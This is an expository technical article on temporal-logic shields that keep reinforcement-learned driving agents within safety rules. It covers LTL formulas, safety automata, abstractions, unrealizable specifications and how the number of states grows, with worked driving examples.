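# Temporal-logic shields for reinforcement-learned driving agents: synthesis, placement and the reach of their guarantees

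## What a shield does and what it is built from

A shield is a small program that restricts a learning agent to actions after which it can still obey a given set of safety rules. The agent here is software that has learned to drive by trial and error, usually in a simulator. The car it drives is called the ego car, to distinguish it from the surrounding traffic. The rules, such as "never cross on red", are written in temporal logic, a logic for describing sequences of events. An engineer computes the shield from these rules and a simplified model of the car and the traffic. The agent still decides whatever the rules leave open, such as how quickly to pull away or when to change lanes.

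### The learning loop and the limits of a penalty

Reinforcement learning runs in a loop. At every time step the agent observes the state of its surroundings and chooses an action. The surroundings move to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that assigns an action to each state. The standard model of the loop is the Markov decision process (MDP): a set of states with one starting state, a set of actions, a reward function, and transition probabilities, which give for each state and action how likely each next state is. If the rewards are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return,

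r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the weight of later rewards. The agent does not know the transition probabilities beforehand. It has to act in order to find out what its actions do.

The Farama Foundation's *Highway*, a widely available practice task for driving agents, is a plain example. The ego car shares a four-lane road with 50 other vehicles, the agent makes one decision per second, and an episode lasts 40 seconds. Speed earns reward on a scale from 20 to 30 metres per second, and a collision costs 1. The general form, in the Farama Foundation's *Rewards*, is

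R = a · (v − v_min) / (v_max − v_min) − b · collision

with v for the current speed and two weights, a and b, that the designer picks.

An agent can accept a penalty of this kind if it earns enough reward elsewhere. Suppose both weights are 1 and there is no discounting. A car that drives at 30 metres per second for the whole episode and crashes in the last second collects 39 points, while a car that keeps to 25 metres per second and never crashes collects 20. An agent that maximises this reward would prefer the first drive.

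The designer can raise the price, of course, and the question is then how high it has to go. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, worked out a way to measure this. They look for the success probability p at which a reward function ranks a risky trip exactly level with leaving the car parked:

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

where G is the total reward of a trip. If parking counts 0, a successful trip 1 and a crash −b, then p = b / (1 + b). With b = 1 the reward function favours driving as soon as more than half of all trips succeed. With b = 1000 it still favours a car that crashes on slightly fewer than one trip in a thousand. Knox and colleagues could apply such tests to nine published reward functions for driving. Seven of them ranked a trip that ends in a crash halfway above a car that never leaves its parking space. None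 required safer driving than the estimated record of a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17, and the strictest would have approved a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as that. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where nobody should expect road standards.)

These were research rewards from 2021 or earlier, and a careful designer can do better, though it is harder than it sounds. A very heavy penalty can teach an agent early in training not to drive at all, so Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a good policy or raising the penalty gradually as the agent improves. The Farama Foundation forbids negative rewards in its driving tasks because an agent that expects only losses may crash early to end the episode.

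*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) identifies two gaps that remain even when the penalty for a collision is set correctly. During training, the agent has to explore by trying actions whose results it does not yet know, and it receives the penalty only after a collision. After training, the agent picks the action it currently estimates to be best, and nothing ensures that this estimate is correct in every state. The paper's demonstrations with a simulated delivery drone show both gaps. In one, a second drone tries to collide with the first. The agent without a shield learned to avoid it only after many collisions, while the shielded agent had none. In the other, wind pushes the drone off course with a probability of 5%, and the agent without a shield settled on the shortest and narrowest route between the buildings, with a relatively high risk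 of hitting one.

More elaborate penalties do not match a shield either. In the simulator LogiCity, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) found considerably fewer violations with a shield than with reward shaping (extra rewards for desirable behaviour) or a Lagrangian method (which adjusts the weight of the penalty during training). However, that shield relies on a learned estimate of safety, so it makes violations rarer but does not rule them out. Ruling them out requires an exact definition of a violation.

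### Rules about sequences of events

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about programs, can express such statements. An LTL formula is true or false of a trace, which is an infinite sequence of moments with certain simple facts true or false at each one. Besides the usual symbols for "not" (¬), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), LTL has four main operators for time: G for "always", X for "at the next moment", F for "eventually" and U for "until".

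Take a first driving sentence:

G (clear ∨ X brake)

The formula G(clear ∨ X brake) means that whenever the road ahead is not clear, the car brakes at the next step. "Clear" holds at a moment when the road ahead is free, and "X brake" holds at a moment if the car is braking one moment later. The ∨ requires at least one of them to hold, and the G extends this requirement to every moment of the trace.

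The second sentence is about a junction:

¬enter U green

In the formula "¬enter U green", "¬enter" means that the car is not entering the junction, and "green" means that the light is green. The operator U requires the left side to hold at every moment before the right side first holds, so the car must stay out until the light turns green. U also requires the right side to hold at some point. If the light is broken and stays red forever, the formula is false even if the car never enters.

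The catch marks the border between safety and liveness properties. Every violation of a safety property shows up after finitely many steps, and nothing later can repair it. The first sentence is a safety property, because one moment with a blocked road, followed by one moment without braking, breaks it for good. A liveness property requires something good to happen eventually, such as "The light turns green at some time." No finite stretch of driving can refute it, since the good thing may still come. The second sentence combines a safety property (no entering before green) with a liveness property (green comes). Alpern and Schneider (1985) proved in *Defining Liveness* that every property can be split this way.

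A requirement with a deadline, such as "the car arrives within 30 minutes", is a safety property because an observer can tell that it has failed if the car has not arrived by minute 30. Without the deadline, the requirement becomes "the car arrives eventually", which is a liveness property.

Basic shields enforce only safety properties, so a car that stays parked forever satisfies "never cross on red". Reaching the destination is left to the reward. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield can at least keep the agent out of states from which it cannot reach the goal, such as an empty battery halfway, and that under further assumptions about how the agent explores, this is enough for it to arrive. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is part of newer work on shields that preserve liveness, using a restricted class of LTL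 formulas.

A computer can conveniently use a safety specification in the form of a safety automaton, a finite machine that reads events and actions one moment at a time and enters an error state exactly when the specification is broken. The first driving sentence needs three states. In the first, the car does not have to brake. When the road is blocked, the automaton moves to the second state, in which the car must brake at the next moment. If the car brakes, the automaton returns to the first state, or stays in the second if the road is still blocked. If the car does not brake, the automaton enters the error state and never leaves it. For this rule, the only information the automaton has to store about the past of the drive is whether the car must brake now.

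### Why watching the present is too late

If such an automaton ran alongside the car as an alarm, it would go off only at the moment of the violation, which is too late for a shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), the founding paper for learning agents, gives the example of a car heading for a cliff, with the rule that it must never go over the edge. Until it falls, the car has broken no rule and the automaton is in a safe state, even though the car needed to slow down long before then.

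A car travelling at 20 metres per second whose brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second needs 20² / (2 · 5) = 40 metres to stop. If it is 39 metres from the edge and can only brake, it is already certain to fall. A shield therefore has to block any earlier action that would bring the car into a state from which a fall is unavoidable, and such states can be far from the edge.

The same paper calculates the exact margin for a water tank whose level must stay below 100 litres. The inflow is at most 2 litres per second, an open valve has to stay open for at least three seconds, and in the worst case nothing flows out. Opening the valve at 94 litres could therefore bring the level to 100, so the shield forbids opening it above 93. This limit follows from the rules and what the engineer knows about the tank, although it isn't written in the rules.

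A shield also needs a model of how the car brakes, because the cliff rule contains nothing about brakes. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore combine the safety automaton with an abstraction, a finite model that keeps only what matters for the safety specification. The model can leave out the route and the passengers' comfort, which don't affect whether the car can stop before the edge, so it is far smaller than the world in which the agent learns. The engineer then uses the automaton and the abstraction to set up a game against the environment, and solves it to find which actions are safe in each state.

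### From circuits to cars

The idea of computing a correct machine directly from a description of its task is much older than reinforcement learning. The logician Alonzo Church raised the problem for digital circuits at a summer institute in 1957, in a paper published as *Applications of recursive arithmetic to the problem of circuit synthesis* (1960). *Towards the Usage of Window Counting Constraints* (2024) describes the task as finding a procedure with finite memory that turns an endless sequence of inputs into an endless sequence of outputs so that the two stand in a required relation. Büchi and Landweber solved the problem in 1969. According to *Finite LTL Synthesis is EXPTIME-complete* (2016), Pnueli and Rosner took it up for LTL in 1989 as a game between two players, and showed that in the worst case the computing time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

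Synthesizing a whole controller takes a lot of computation, and someone has to specify everything it should do. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) avoid both problems by leaving the complicated design as it is and computing only a small attachment, the shield, that enforces a few critical properties. Their example is a controller for the traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road. The controller may take account of pedestrians, traffic flow and the weather, and may be far too complex to verify. The shield enforces only three rules: the two roads never have green together, both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and green never passes from one road to the other without a moment of red for both. An automaton with three states plus an error state covers all three rules. Older enforcement methods would halt a program at a violation or delay its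 actions until they had proved harmless. Neither works for a traffic light or a moving car, which must produce some output at every moment.

Alshiekh and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning in 2017 and presented the paper at the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Others had developed similar methods. Könighofer and colleagues mention supervisory control theory, in which a high-level controller disables some actions of a lower-level one, and Fulton and Platzer's use of a theorem prover. Their review, published in Communications of the ACM in November 2025, describes the first uses of shields in robotics and autonomous driving as recent first steps.

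### Two promises and their condition

The shields constructed in the founding paper have two proven properties. The first is correctness, which means that every sequence of states and actions the MDP, the agent and the shield can produce together satisfies the safety specification, and that the shield always leaves the agent at least one action. This holds from the first step of training, however badly the agent drives.

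The second guarantee is minimal interference: a shield forbids an action only if, according to the abstraction, the action could lead to an unavoidable violation. To prove this, Alshiekh and colleagues construct, for any forbidden action, another MDP that agrees with the abstraction and with everything observed so far, and in which the action creates some probability of a violation whatever the agent does afterwards. The shield cannot distinguish this MDP from the real one, so it has to block the action.

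Correctness and minimal interference are guaranteed only relative to the model. If the car on the road does something that the abstraction rules out, say because wet asphalt doubles its braking distance, the proof of correctness no longer applies. Könighofer and colleagues add the case of a camera that misclassifies an object. A shield can keep the car out of every state labelled "collision", but it cannot correct a wrong label. An abstraction that allows too much makes the shield too restrictive. If it allows other cars to brake infinitely hard at any moment, the shield remains correct but forbids a good deal of ordinary driving. Its interference is still minimal in the formal sense, because the resulting collisions are possible in the model, but it is more than real traffic requires. Much of the difficulty in building a shield is finding a model that errs on the cautious side and still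 lets the car move.

Providing both guarantees together also requires rules that allow no violations. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) proved in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that if a rule allows violations up to some probability, no shield can in general guarantee that limit and also leave every safe policy unchanged.

To build a shield, an engineer first writes the driving rules as automata, then models the car and the traffic with finitely many states, and then solves the resulting game to find the safe actions. The engineer also decides whether to place the shield before or after the agent. Where no action is safe against every possible driver, a limit on risk replaces the absolute rule, and the shield must be adapted if sensor readings are late or uncertain. The finished shield must then work with continuous vehicle motion, in simulated traffic and finally on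 the road, where the engineer can no longer control whether the model's assumptions hold.

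## Writing the driving rules as automata

Legislators write traffic law for people, who know roughly what counts as dense traffic or a lane change. A shield needs these notions defined as conditions that a computer can evaluate at every time step, and it needs the rule itself as a safety automaton. The engineer first translates the legal text into a formula, which takes judgement, and most of the errors described below arise in this step. Software can then convert the formula into the automaton.

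### From the legal text to a formula

The basic facts in a formula, its propositions, are each true or false at a given step. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, worked out a set of them for German dual carriageways. They split each rule of the traffic code into a premise, which describes when the rule applies, and a conclusion, which describes what the driver must then do:

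G (premise → conclusion)

Exceptions to a rule go into its premise with a "not" in front. German law, for example, forbids overtaking on the right except in dense traffic and in an acceleration lane, so the premise has to include "not in dense traffic" and "not in an acceleration lane".

Many propositions also need a threshold, which the law seldom specifies. Esterle and colleagues count traffic as dense if at least eight other vehicles are within 20 metres. The traffic code also requires a "substantially higher" speed for overtaking. They found no figure for cars, so they used the 10 km/h difference that courts had set for trucks. A shield built on such a formula enforces the rule with these thresholds, though a judge might choose different ones.

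The rule about red lights looks simpler. *Road Traffic Law Adaptive Decision-making for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2022) takes it from Article 40 of a Chinese regulation, under which a red light prohibits the vehicles in its lane from proceeding, and turns it into an "always" formula. A short version is

G (red → ¬cross)

"Cross" has to be true only in the step in which the front of the car passes over the stop line. If it were true whenever the car is past the line, a car that entered on green and was still in the junction when the light changed would break the rule without having done anything wrong.

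A second rule keeps the car from weaving. It allows no new lane change in the two steps after one:

G (change → X ¬change ∧ XX ¬change)

Here ∧ means "and", and XX means "two steps later". The proposition "change" should be true only in the step in which a lane change begins. If it were true for as long as the car is crossing a lane boundary, a car that takes three steps to change lanes would break the rule in the second step of its first lane change.

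### From the formula to the automaton

One can build the automaton by hand by working out, after each step, which requirements the car must still meet. The formula G(red → ¬cross) requires that the car not cross now if the light is red now, and that the same formula hold from the next step on. Once the car has met the first requirement, only the second is left, which is the original formula again. The automaton therefore stores no history and needs only one safe state. It stays in that state until "red" and "cross" are both true at the same step, and then moves permanently to the error state.

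The lane-change rule leaves debts. After a lane change, the car owes two steps without another one. After the first of these it owes one, and after the second it owes nothing. These three levels of debt are the three safe states:

| State | What the car still owes | Next state if it keeps its lane | Next state if it starts a lane change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | nothing | Free | Wait 2 |
| Wait 2 | no lane change in this step or the next | Wait 1 | Error |
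| Wait 1 | no lane change in this step | Free | Error |
| Error | the rule is already broken | Error | Error |

The sequence "change, keep, keep, change" is therefore allowed, while "change, keep, change" reaches the error state at the third step. If each step lasts one second, the car can begin a lane change at most once every three seconds.

In the water tank example of Alshiekh and colleagues, a rule of the same form requires the valve to stay closed for two more steps after it closes. Their formula, G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close), is longer because "open" and "close" describe the valve's position, so detecting a switch takes two consecutive steps.

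To enforce several rules, the engineer runs their automata in parallel and treats an error in any of them as an error of the whole. The numbers of safe states multiply, so the red-light rule and the lane-change rule together need 1 × 3 = 3 safe states. Ten rules with three safe states each can need 3¹⁰ = 59,049, not counting the states in the road model.

Esterle and colleagues left the translation to Spot, a software library for temporal logic. The general method uses bad prefixes, which are finite beginnings of a trace that violate the formula however the trace continues. Zhu, Tabajara and colleagues (2017), in *A Symbolic Approach to Safety LTL Synthesis*, build a finite automaton that recognises exactly the bad prefixes of a formula. The corresponding safety automaton accepts the traces that have no bad prefix. They also use a quick test for safety properties. They move every "not" inwards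 until it stands directly in front of a proposition, and if the resulting formula contains no U (and no F, which is a special case of U), it is a safety property.

The German ban on overtaking on the right passes this test. The forbidden manoeuvre is described with two "until" operators (U), since the car is behind another car until it is to that car's right, and stays on the right until it is in front. The rule negates this whole sequence, and moving the negation inwards replaces each U with a different operator. This result fits the rule, because a car that completes the manoeuvre has broken the rule at a definite moment.

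According to Zhu and colleagues, the number of states in the automaton grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula in the worst case. *Symbolic Solution of Emerson-Lei Games for Reactive Synthesis* (2023) uses a compressed form of the automaton, which describes states by the values of yes/no variables and has size 2ⁿ for a formula of length n. Short driving rules stay far below these bounds. For example, the lane-change formula has eleven symbols, and its automaton has three safe states.

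### Rules about reaching a goal

"Eventually reach the exit", or F exit, is a liveness property, so no safety automaton can express it. An automaton with a waiting state and an arrived state would have no step that leads to an error, so a shield would have nothing to forbid.

Ordinary wording can also introduce liveness unintentionally. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of traffic law in logic, gives the example of a red light, where "the car must eventually stop before the intersection". Taken literally, as G(red → F stop), this is a liveness property, so a car could satisfy it by running the red light and stopping on a later approach to the intersection.

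The simplest remedy is a deadline. Zhu and colleagues say they study safety formulas because engineers often need to specify a time by which the good thing must happen. "Reach the exit within k steps" needs no U, because it expands to exit ∨ X exit ∨ XX exit and so on. The automaton then becomes a countdown. For 30 minutes at one step per second, it has about 1,800 safe states, or about 5,400 when combined with the lane-change rule. The larger drawback is that the car can no longer guarantee on its own that it will obey the rule. If the model allows a 31-minute traffic jam, no way of driving is certain to meet the deadline, so no shield exists.

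A shield can instead block only actions that would make the exit unreachable, such as staying in the left lane until it is too late to move over. The model must then include the route, and the car may still delay indefinitely without ever taking the exit.

*Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, from November 2025, takes this second approach and adds a way to correct wrong assumptions. GR(1) formulas have the form "if the environment satisfies the assumptions, the system satisfies the guarantees". Each side may contain initial conditions, rules relating one step to the next, and goals of the form GF p, meaning that p is true infinitely often. This restriction reduces the computing time from doubly exponential to polynomial.

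While the agent runs, a monitor checks the assumptions. When one fails, the system pauses the agent, and a learning program weakens the assumptions until they fit what has happened. If no shield exists under the weaker assumptions, the program weakens the guarantees too. A synthesis tool then computes a new shield. The paper proves that the repaired specification always has a shield and that the agent can continue from where it is. The goals then remain reachable, but the shield does not force the agent to pursue them.

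The paper tested a mine pump and the Atari game Seaquest, but not driving. The pump must run after high water and stay off after methane. The original specification assumes that the two never occur together, but in the evaluation they did. Over ten training runs, agents with the adaptive shield always met the repaired guarantees and averaged a reward of −765. Agents with a fixed shield for the original guarantees averaged slightly more, −747, but never met the repaired ones. A fixed controller computed from the repaired specification always met them but averaged only −1,018, because it left no choices to a learning agent.

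In Seaquest, a submarine began to lose oxygen twice as fast as the specification assumed. Agents with the adaptive shield always kept enough oxygen, as did agents whose shield had the correct oxygen model from the start, while agents with the unrepaired shield always failed. The average reward was 59 (standard error 20) with the adaptive shield and 76 (standard error 14) with the shield that was correct from the start, so five training runs are too few to tell whether the rewards really differ.

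On a road, the timing of the repair would be a problem, because it starts only after an assumption has failed, and a car at 20 metres per second cannot pause the way a game can. The paper also identifies the repair loop as a possible bottleneck for large specifications. An engineer would have to decide in advance which guarantees the program may weaken. Dropping the requirement that the pump run when there is methane is sensible, but the program should not be allowed to weaken "never cross on red".

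The shield in *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) does force progress. It counts how often the agent has passed up an action that leads towards the goal, and makes that action more likely each time. Suppose a car is circling a roundabout and its policy takes the exit with a probability of only 1%. The shield adds γ times the number of missed exits to this probability, then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to 1. With γ = 0.1, the probability of leaving is 34% after five missed exits and 67% after twenty. The shield also removes any action whose probability falls to a set threshold. With a threshold of 10%, it removes "keep circling" after 89 missed exits, so the car must leave.

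Raising γ gets the agent to the goal sooner but keeps it less close to what it has learned. The method requires knowing every state that each action can lead to, but not the probability of reaching it. Anand and colleagues tested it on a simulated robot in a grid, not on driving.

*Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2026) enforces deadlines while the agent is still learning. Tasks are written in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL with time windows and measured quantities. Instead of using an automaton, the program compares the time left with the worst-case travel time at each step. Suppose the agent has 40 seconds to reach a charging station that is 30 metres away and can move off at 0.5 metres per second. The worst-case distance is 30 + 0.5 · 40 = 50 metres. If wind can reduce the agent's top speed from 2 to 1.5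 metres per second, the journey takes up to about 33 seconds, so the agent has about 7 seconds to spare and may go on exploring. As this margin shrinks, the program makes the smallest correction to the agent's action that keeps the task on schedule.

In the first simulation, the agent had to visit one of two moving charging stations in every window of 90 steps, and it did so 99.56% of the time during training. In the second, it also had to reach two randomly moving targets within set windows and stay at each for ten steps, and it succeeded 95.2% of the time. The misses were mainly late arrivals, and the paper proves a bound on the delay. Both agents earned less reward than an agent without these tasks, because they had to keep leaving the area where the reward was. Yüksel and colleagues mention driving only as an illustration, and their simulated agent, unlike a car, can move in any direction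 at any moment.

### When no shield exists

The program that computes a shield treats everything the car does not control, such as traffic lights and other drivers, as an opponent. If this opponent can force a violation of the specification whatever the car does, no shield exists, and the specification is unrealizable.

Suppose a car must keep moving, G move, and must never enter an occupied junction, G(occupied → ¬enter). The car is two steps away from the junction, and the opponent keeps the junction occupied for three steps. The car reaches the line in the first two steps. In the third, it can move only by entering the junction, so it has to break one of the rules. A shield can enforce either rule on its own. The two formulas are also consistent, since a car that finds the junction free obeys both. But no shield can enforce both from this position, because the model allows the junction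 to be occupied when the car reaches it.

The reason is easy to see here, but it may not be with twenty rules, and the opponent's full strategy can be an automaton too large for anyone to read. Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, look for the shortest piece of that strategy that explains the failure. Their program writes out the specification for a fixed number of steps, and a solver searches for a sequence of opponent's moves that leads to a violation whatever the system does. If there is none, the program adds a step and searches again. In one of their examples, the opponent picks an integer x and the system picks an integer y at each step. If x is below 2, y must be above 1 in the next step. If x is 2 or more, y must be below x in the same step. The opponent wins by picking x = 1 and then x = 2, because no integer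 lies between 1 and 2.

Rodríguez and colleagues call such a fixed sequence an unconditional explanation. For the junction, it would be "occupied, occupied, occupied". Sometimes the opponent can win only by reacting, for instance by blocking whichever of two lanes the car chooses. This requires a conditional explanation, which states the opponent's response to each move the car might make.

Their drone example shows how the two kinds of explanation help to find the mistake. No shield could keep the drone clear of obstacles in the wind. The unconditional explanation showed that the specification allowed wind too strong for any drone to resist. In the conditional explanation, the wind reversed from one step to the next, which real wind does not do, so the engineer could rule out such reversals.

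Conditional explanations take much longer to compute than unconditional ones. On sixteen variants of industrial specifications, the faster of the two methods took 8 to 14 seconds, plus a few seconds of preparation, to search 100 steps for an unconditional explanation. A conditional search over ten steps took between six minutes and an hour and a half. Rodríguez and colleagues did not test a driving agent.

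Once the engineer knows the reason, there are usually several repairs. At the junction, the rule could be relaxed so that the car must keep moving unless the junction ahead is occupied. That gives a shield, but cross traffic that never clears could hold the car for ever. If the car must also get across eventually, the engineer has to assume GF ¬occupied, meaning that the junction becomes free again and again. The mine pump specification similarly had to assume that two consecutive steps without methane keep recurring, because permanent methane would have kept the pump off for ever.

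Some conflicts are in the law itself. On German motorways, traffic on the main carriageway has the right of way, but where a lane ends, drivers in the continuing lane must let the others in one by one. Esterle and colleagues point out that the code does not make the second rule an exception to the first, so the two contradict each other. Someone has to decide which rule ranks higher, because a better model of the traffic cannot resolve the contradiction.

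### Faults that a shield can hide

A shield may exist for a faulty specification, and then the fault appears only in how the car behaves. *A Consistency Analysis Method for Traffic Sequence Charts* (2024) translated nine of Esterle's highway rules into a graphical notation and found conflicts among them. One rule required drivers to keep right but omitted the exceptions, so it forbade every other lane and the rules about changing lanes could never apply.

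A rule whose premise never holds is vacuous. No car can break it, so a test log with no violations looks like perfect obedience. Engineers can detect this by counting how often the premise is true. Esterle and colleagues show how much that count matters in recordings of human drivers, where lane changes without a safe distance to the car behind make up a very small share of the whole recording but about a quarter of all lane changes.

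The missing exception in the keep-right rule also makes the shield block lawful driving. A car behind a broken-down truck in the right lane, for example, would have to stay there. Recordings of human drivers can also reveal such faults. If people break a formalized rule nearly 100% of the time when it applies, Esterle and colleagues suspect that the formula is wrong. Lower rates are harder to interpret. In their data, German drivers were closer to the car in front than the rule allows about 8% of the time, and drivers in China about 4%, which could mean careless driving or a threshold that is too strict.

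An agent that never moves breaks no safety rule, so the engineer has to count arrivals as well as violations. If the agent never arrives and the shield permits only "wait" at every step, the rules or the model are too strict. If the shield also permits "go" but the agent never chooses it, the fault is in the reward or the training.

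## Modelling the car and the traffic with finitely many states

Once the rules are written as automata, the engineer needs a model of how the car and the traffic move, called the abstraction. It must have finitely many states because the program that computes the shield has to determine which actions are safe in each one.

### Labels and possible traces

Alshiekh and colleagues build the abstraction from an observer function and an automaton. The observer function f maps each state s of the real system to a label f(s), which holds the information the shield will receive. The automaton reads one label and one action per time step and has an error state. It is an abstraction if no sequence of labels and actions that the real system can produce leads to the error state. A sequence that reaches this state is therefore impossible in the real system, whereas one that reaches the error state of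 a safety automaton is forbidden.

To be a sound abstraction, the automaton must accept every sequence that occurs in reality, though it may also accept some that never do. Suppose the label gives the distance to a stop line in cells of 5 metres, rounded down. Cars 26 and 29 metres away then both have label 5. If each drives 8 metres, the first is 18 metres from the line (label 3) and the second is 21 metres from it (label 4), so a sound automaton has to accept both labels after this move. If it accepted only label 4, the shield could overestimate the car's distance from the line.

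The abstraction leaves out anything irrelevant to the safety rules, such as the temperature in the drone example of Könighofer and colleagues. An engineer can also leave out something that affects safety if the automaton allows for all its possible values. For example, a model without the road surface must always allow for wet-road braking distances, so the shield will restrict the car as much in dry weather as in rain.

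Alshiekh and colleagues count any sequence that the abstraction rules out as a win for the car, since the shield only has to work in surroundings that match the model. If such a sequence does occur on the road, the shield moves to a state in which the game is already won and allows every action from then on, so the car loses its protection just when the model has turned out to be wrong. An engineer would want a fallback. For the related case of a system that has left the safe states, Könighofer and colleagues suggest a fixed action such as braking.

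### What other drivers may do

Nobody has an equation for how other drivers behave, and there may be no data for estimating how likely they are to brake or change lanes. Könighofer and colleagues give this as one reason for modelling other drivers as an opponent, without probabilities. The model then treats common and extremely rare manoeuvres alike.

The opponent needs limits, because an unlimited one would always win. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) models a platoon, a column of cars in which the environment drives the front car and an agent drives each of the others. Once per second, each car, including the front one, changes its speed by −2, 0 or 2 metres per second. Speeds range from −10 to 20 metres per second, so the cars can reverse. Every gap must stay above 0 and below 200 metres.

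A car in the middle of the platoon cannot have a shield that watches only the gap ahead, because the car cannot stop the one behind from hitting it. In the model, a collision brings both cars to a standstill, after which the damaged car can no longer control the gap ahead. Brorholt and colleagues therefore assumed that the car behind never hits the one in front. This is justified in their platoon, because the car behind has a shield that prevents such a collision. On a public road, the car behind usually has a human driver, so the assumption is not guaranteed to hold.

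The gap that the ego car must keep depends on the limit the model sets on the front car's braking. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, and the ego car, which is behind, reacts after one second and then brakes at 5 m/s². It needs 20 + 40 = 60 metres to stop. If the model assumes that the front car also brakes at no more than 5 m/s², the front car travels at least 40 metres before stopping, so a gap of 20 metres is enough. If the front car may brake at 8 m/s², it can stop within 25 metres, and the gap has to be 35 metres. With no limit, the gap has to be 60 metres, and on a busy road other drivers would keep moving into it.

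### A car approaching a stop line

As a small example of a complete model, consider a car approaching a stop line at a light that stays red, with no other cars nearby. The distance d from the front of the car to the line is a whole number of 5-metre cells, from 0 to 10. The speed v is 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step, and a step lasts one second, so the top speed is 15 metres per second, or 54 km/h.

At each step the agent chooses to brake, hold or accelerate, which changes the speed by a = −1, 0 or +1. The car then moves as many cells as its new speed:

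v′ = v + a (but never below 0 or above 3)

d′ = d − v′

If d′ is negative, the car has crossed the line, and that is the violation. For a car six cells from the line at speed 2, the three actions have these results:

| Action | New speed | New distance |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 1 | 5 |
| Hold | 2 | 4 |
| Accelerate | 3 | 3 |

A car one cell from the line at speed 2 would cross it by choosing "hold", because it would move two cells.

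The model has 44 states, one for each combination of 11 distances and 4 speeds, plus an error state for a car that has crossed. The red-light rule has a single safe state, so combining it with the model adds no states. The environment has no choices, since the light never changes and the car always moves a whole number of cells. The model simplifies the physics by applying the new speed from the start of the step, whereas a real car slows down over the whole second. We therefore still need to check whether the model is sound for a real car.

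### A car that circles a block

Alshiekh and colleagues used a far coarser label for their driving experiment. A simulated car learns to drive clockwise around a block in a 480 by 480 pixel area without hitting a wall. In each step, the agent chooses one of eight headings, and the car moves 3 pixels and turns up to 7.5 degrees towards that heading. The agent receives the car's exact position and heading, while the shield receives only a label that shows which side of the car is less than 60 pixels from a wall. Because this label has so few possible values, computing the shield took two seconds.

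Whether the label appears early enough depends on how tightly the car can turn. The car moves 3 pixels per step and turns by at most 7.5 degrees (0.131 radians), so its tightest circle has a radius of 3 / 0.131 ≈ 23 pixels. A car heading straight for a wall needs 90 / 7.5 = 12 steps to turn parallel to it and gets about 23 pixels closer in that time. Because the car moves 3 pixels at a time, the label may first appear at 57 pixels from the wall instead of 60. That leaves about 34 pixels to spare, though the car's own length may use up part of them. In a corner, the car also has to turn towards the free side, so the label has to show where the wall is.

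The 60-pixel distance suits this car's speed. At s pixels per step, the turning radius is about 7.6 · s, and the car may cover another s pixels before the label appears. The sum stays below 60 pixels only for speeds up to just under 7 pixels per step. A faster car would need the label to appear sooner, and a car with variable speed would need either its speed in the label or a distance that suits its top speed.

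### How the number of states grows

Each new quantity in the model multiplies the number of states. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives sizes for shields in the Farama Foundation's highway task, where the shield has to keep a distance of 20 metres from other vehicles:

| Lanes | Speed of the ego car | Size of the shield |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | fixed | 358 |
| 2 | variable | 3,553 |
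| 3 | fixed | 8,355 |
| 3 | variable | 232,216 |

With two lanes, letting the car change its speed made the shield 10 times as large. Adding a third lane while keeping the car's speed fixed made it 23 times as large. Both changes together made it almost 650 times as large. The smallest shield took 0.1 seconds to compute and the largest took 50 seconds, so these sizes are still manageable.

Each additional car in the platoon of Brorholt and colleagues adds a speed and a gap, which multiplies the number of states. If speeds come in steps of 2 metres per second and gaps in whole metres, there are 16 speeds and 199 permitted gaps. Two cars then have 16² · 199 ≈ 51,000 states and three cars have 16³ · 199² ≈ 162 million. A fourth car would give about 500 billion. According to Könighofer and colleagues, the best shielding methods can handle models with billions of states.

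Brorholt and colleagues tried to compute a single shield for three cars but stopped after 12 hours with less than 3% of the work done, a rate at which it would have taken more than two weeks. When they reduced the maximum gap from 200 to 50 metres, the joint shield took 78 minutes to compute, while separate shields for the individual cars took 3 seconds. With the full range of gaps, one separate shield took 6.5 seconds, and copies of it served a platoon of ten because all the following cars face the same task. Separate shields are faster to compute because the assumption about the car behind lets each one consider only two speeds and one gap. However, the cars cannot coordinate, so separate shields may forbid manoeuvres that a joint shield would allow.

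Larger cells also reduce the number of states, but the survey *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (2023) notes that a coarse abstraction can make the behaviour overly cautious. If the label rounds distances down, a car 19 metres from the stop line counts as 15 metres away with 5-metre cells and 10 metres away with 10-metre cells. The shield would make it brake earlier than necessary.

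### Models learned from observation

Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their method. For some systems, nobody can write down a model, and several groups have tried to learn one from the agent's experience instead.

In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) record everything the agent does and observes as a tree of histories. A program then merges points in the tree that seem to behave alike, to turn the tree into a compact automaton. It computes a shield from this automaton and the safety rules, and repeats the process as new data arrive. The merging lets the shield generalise. If a left turn at one point ended in a wall, the shield also blocks left turns at other points merged with it.

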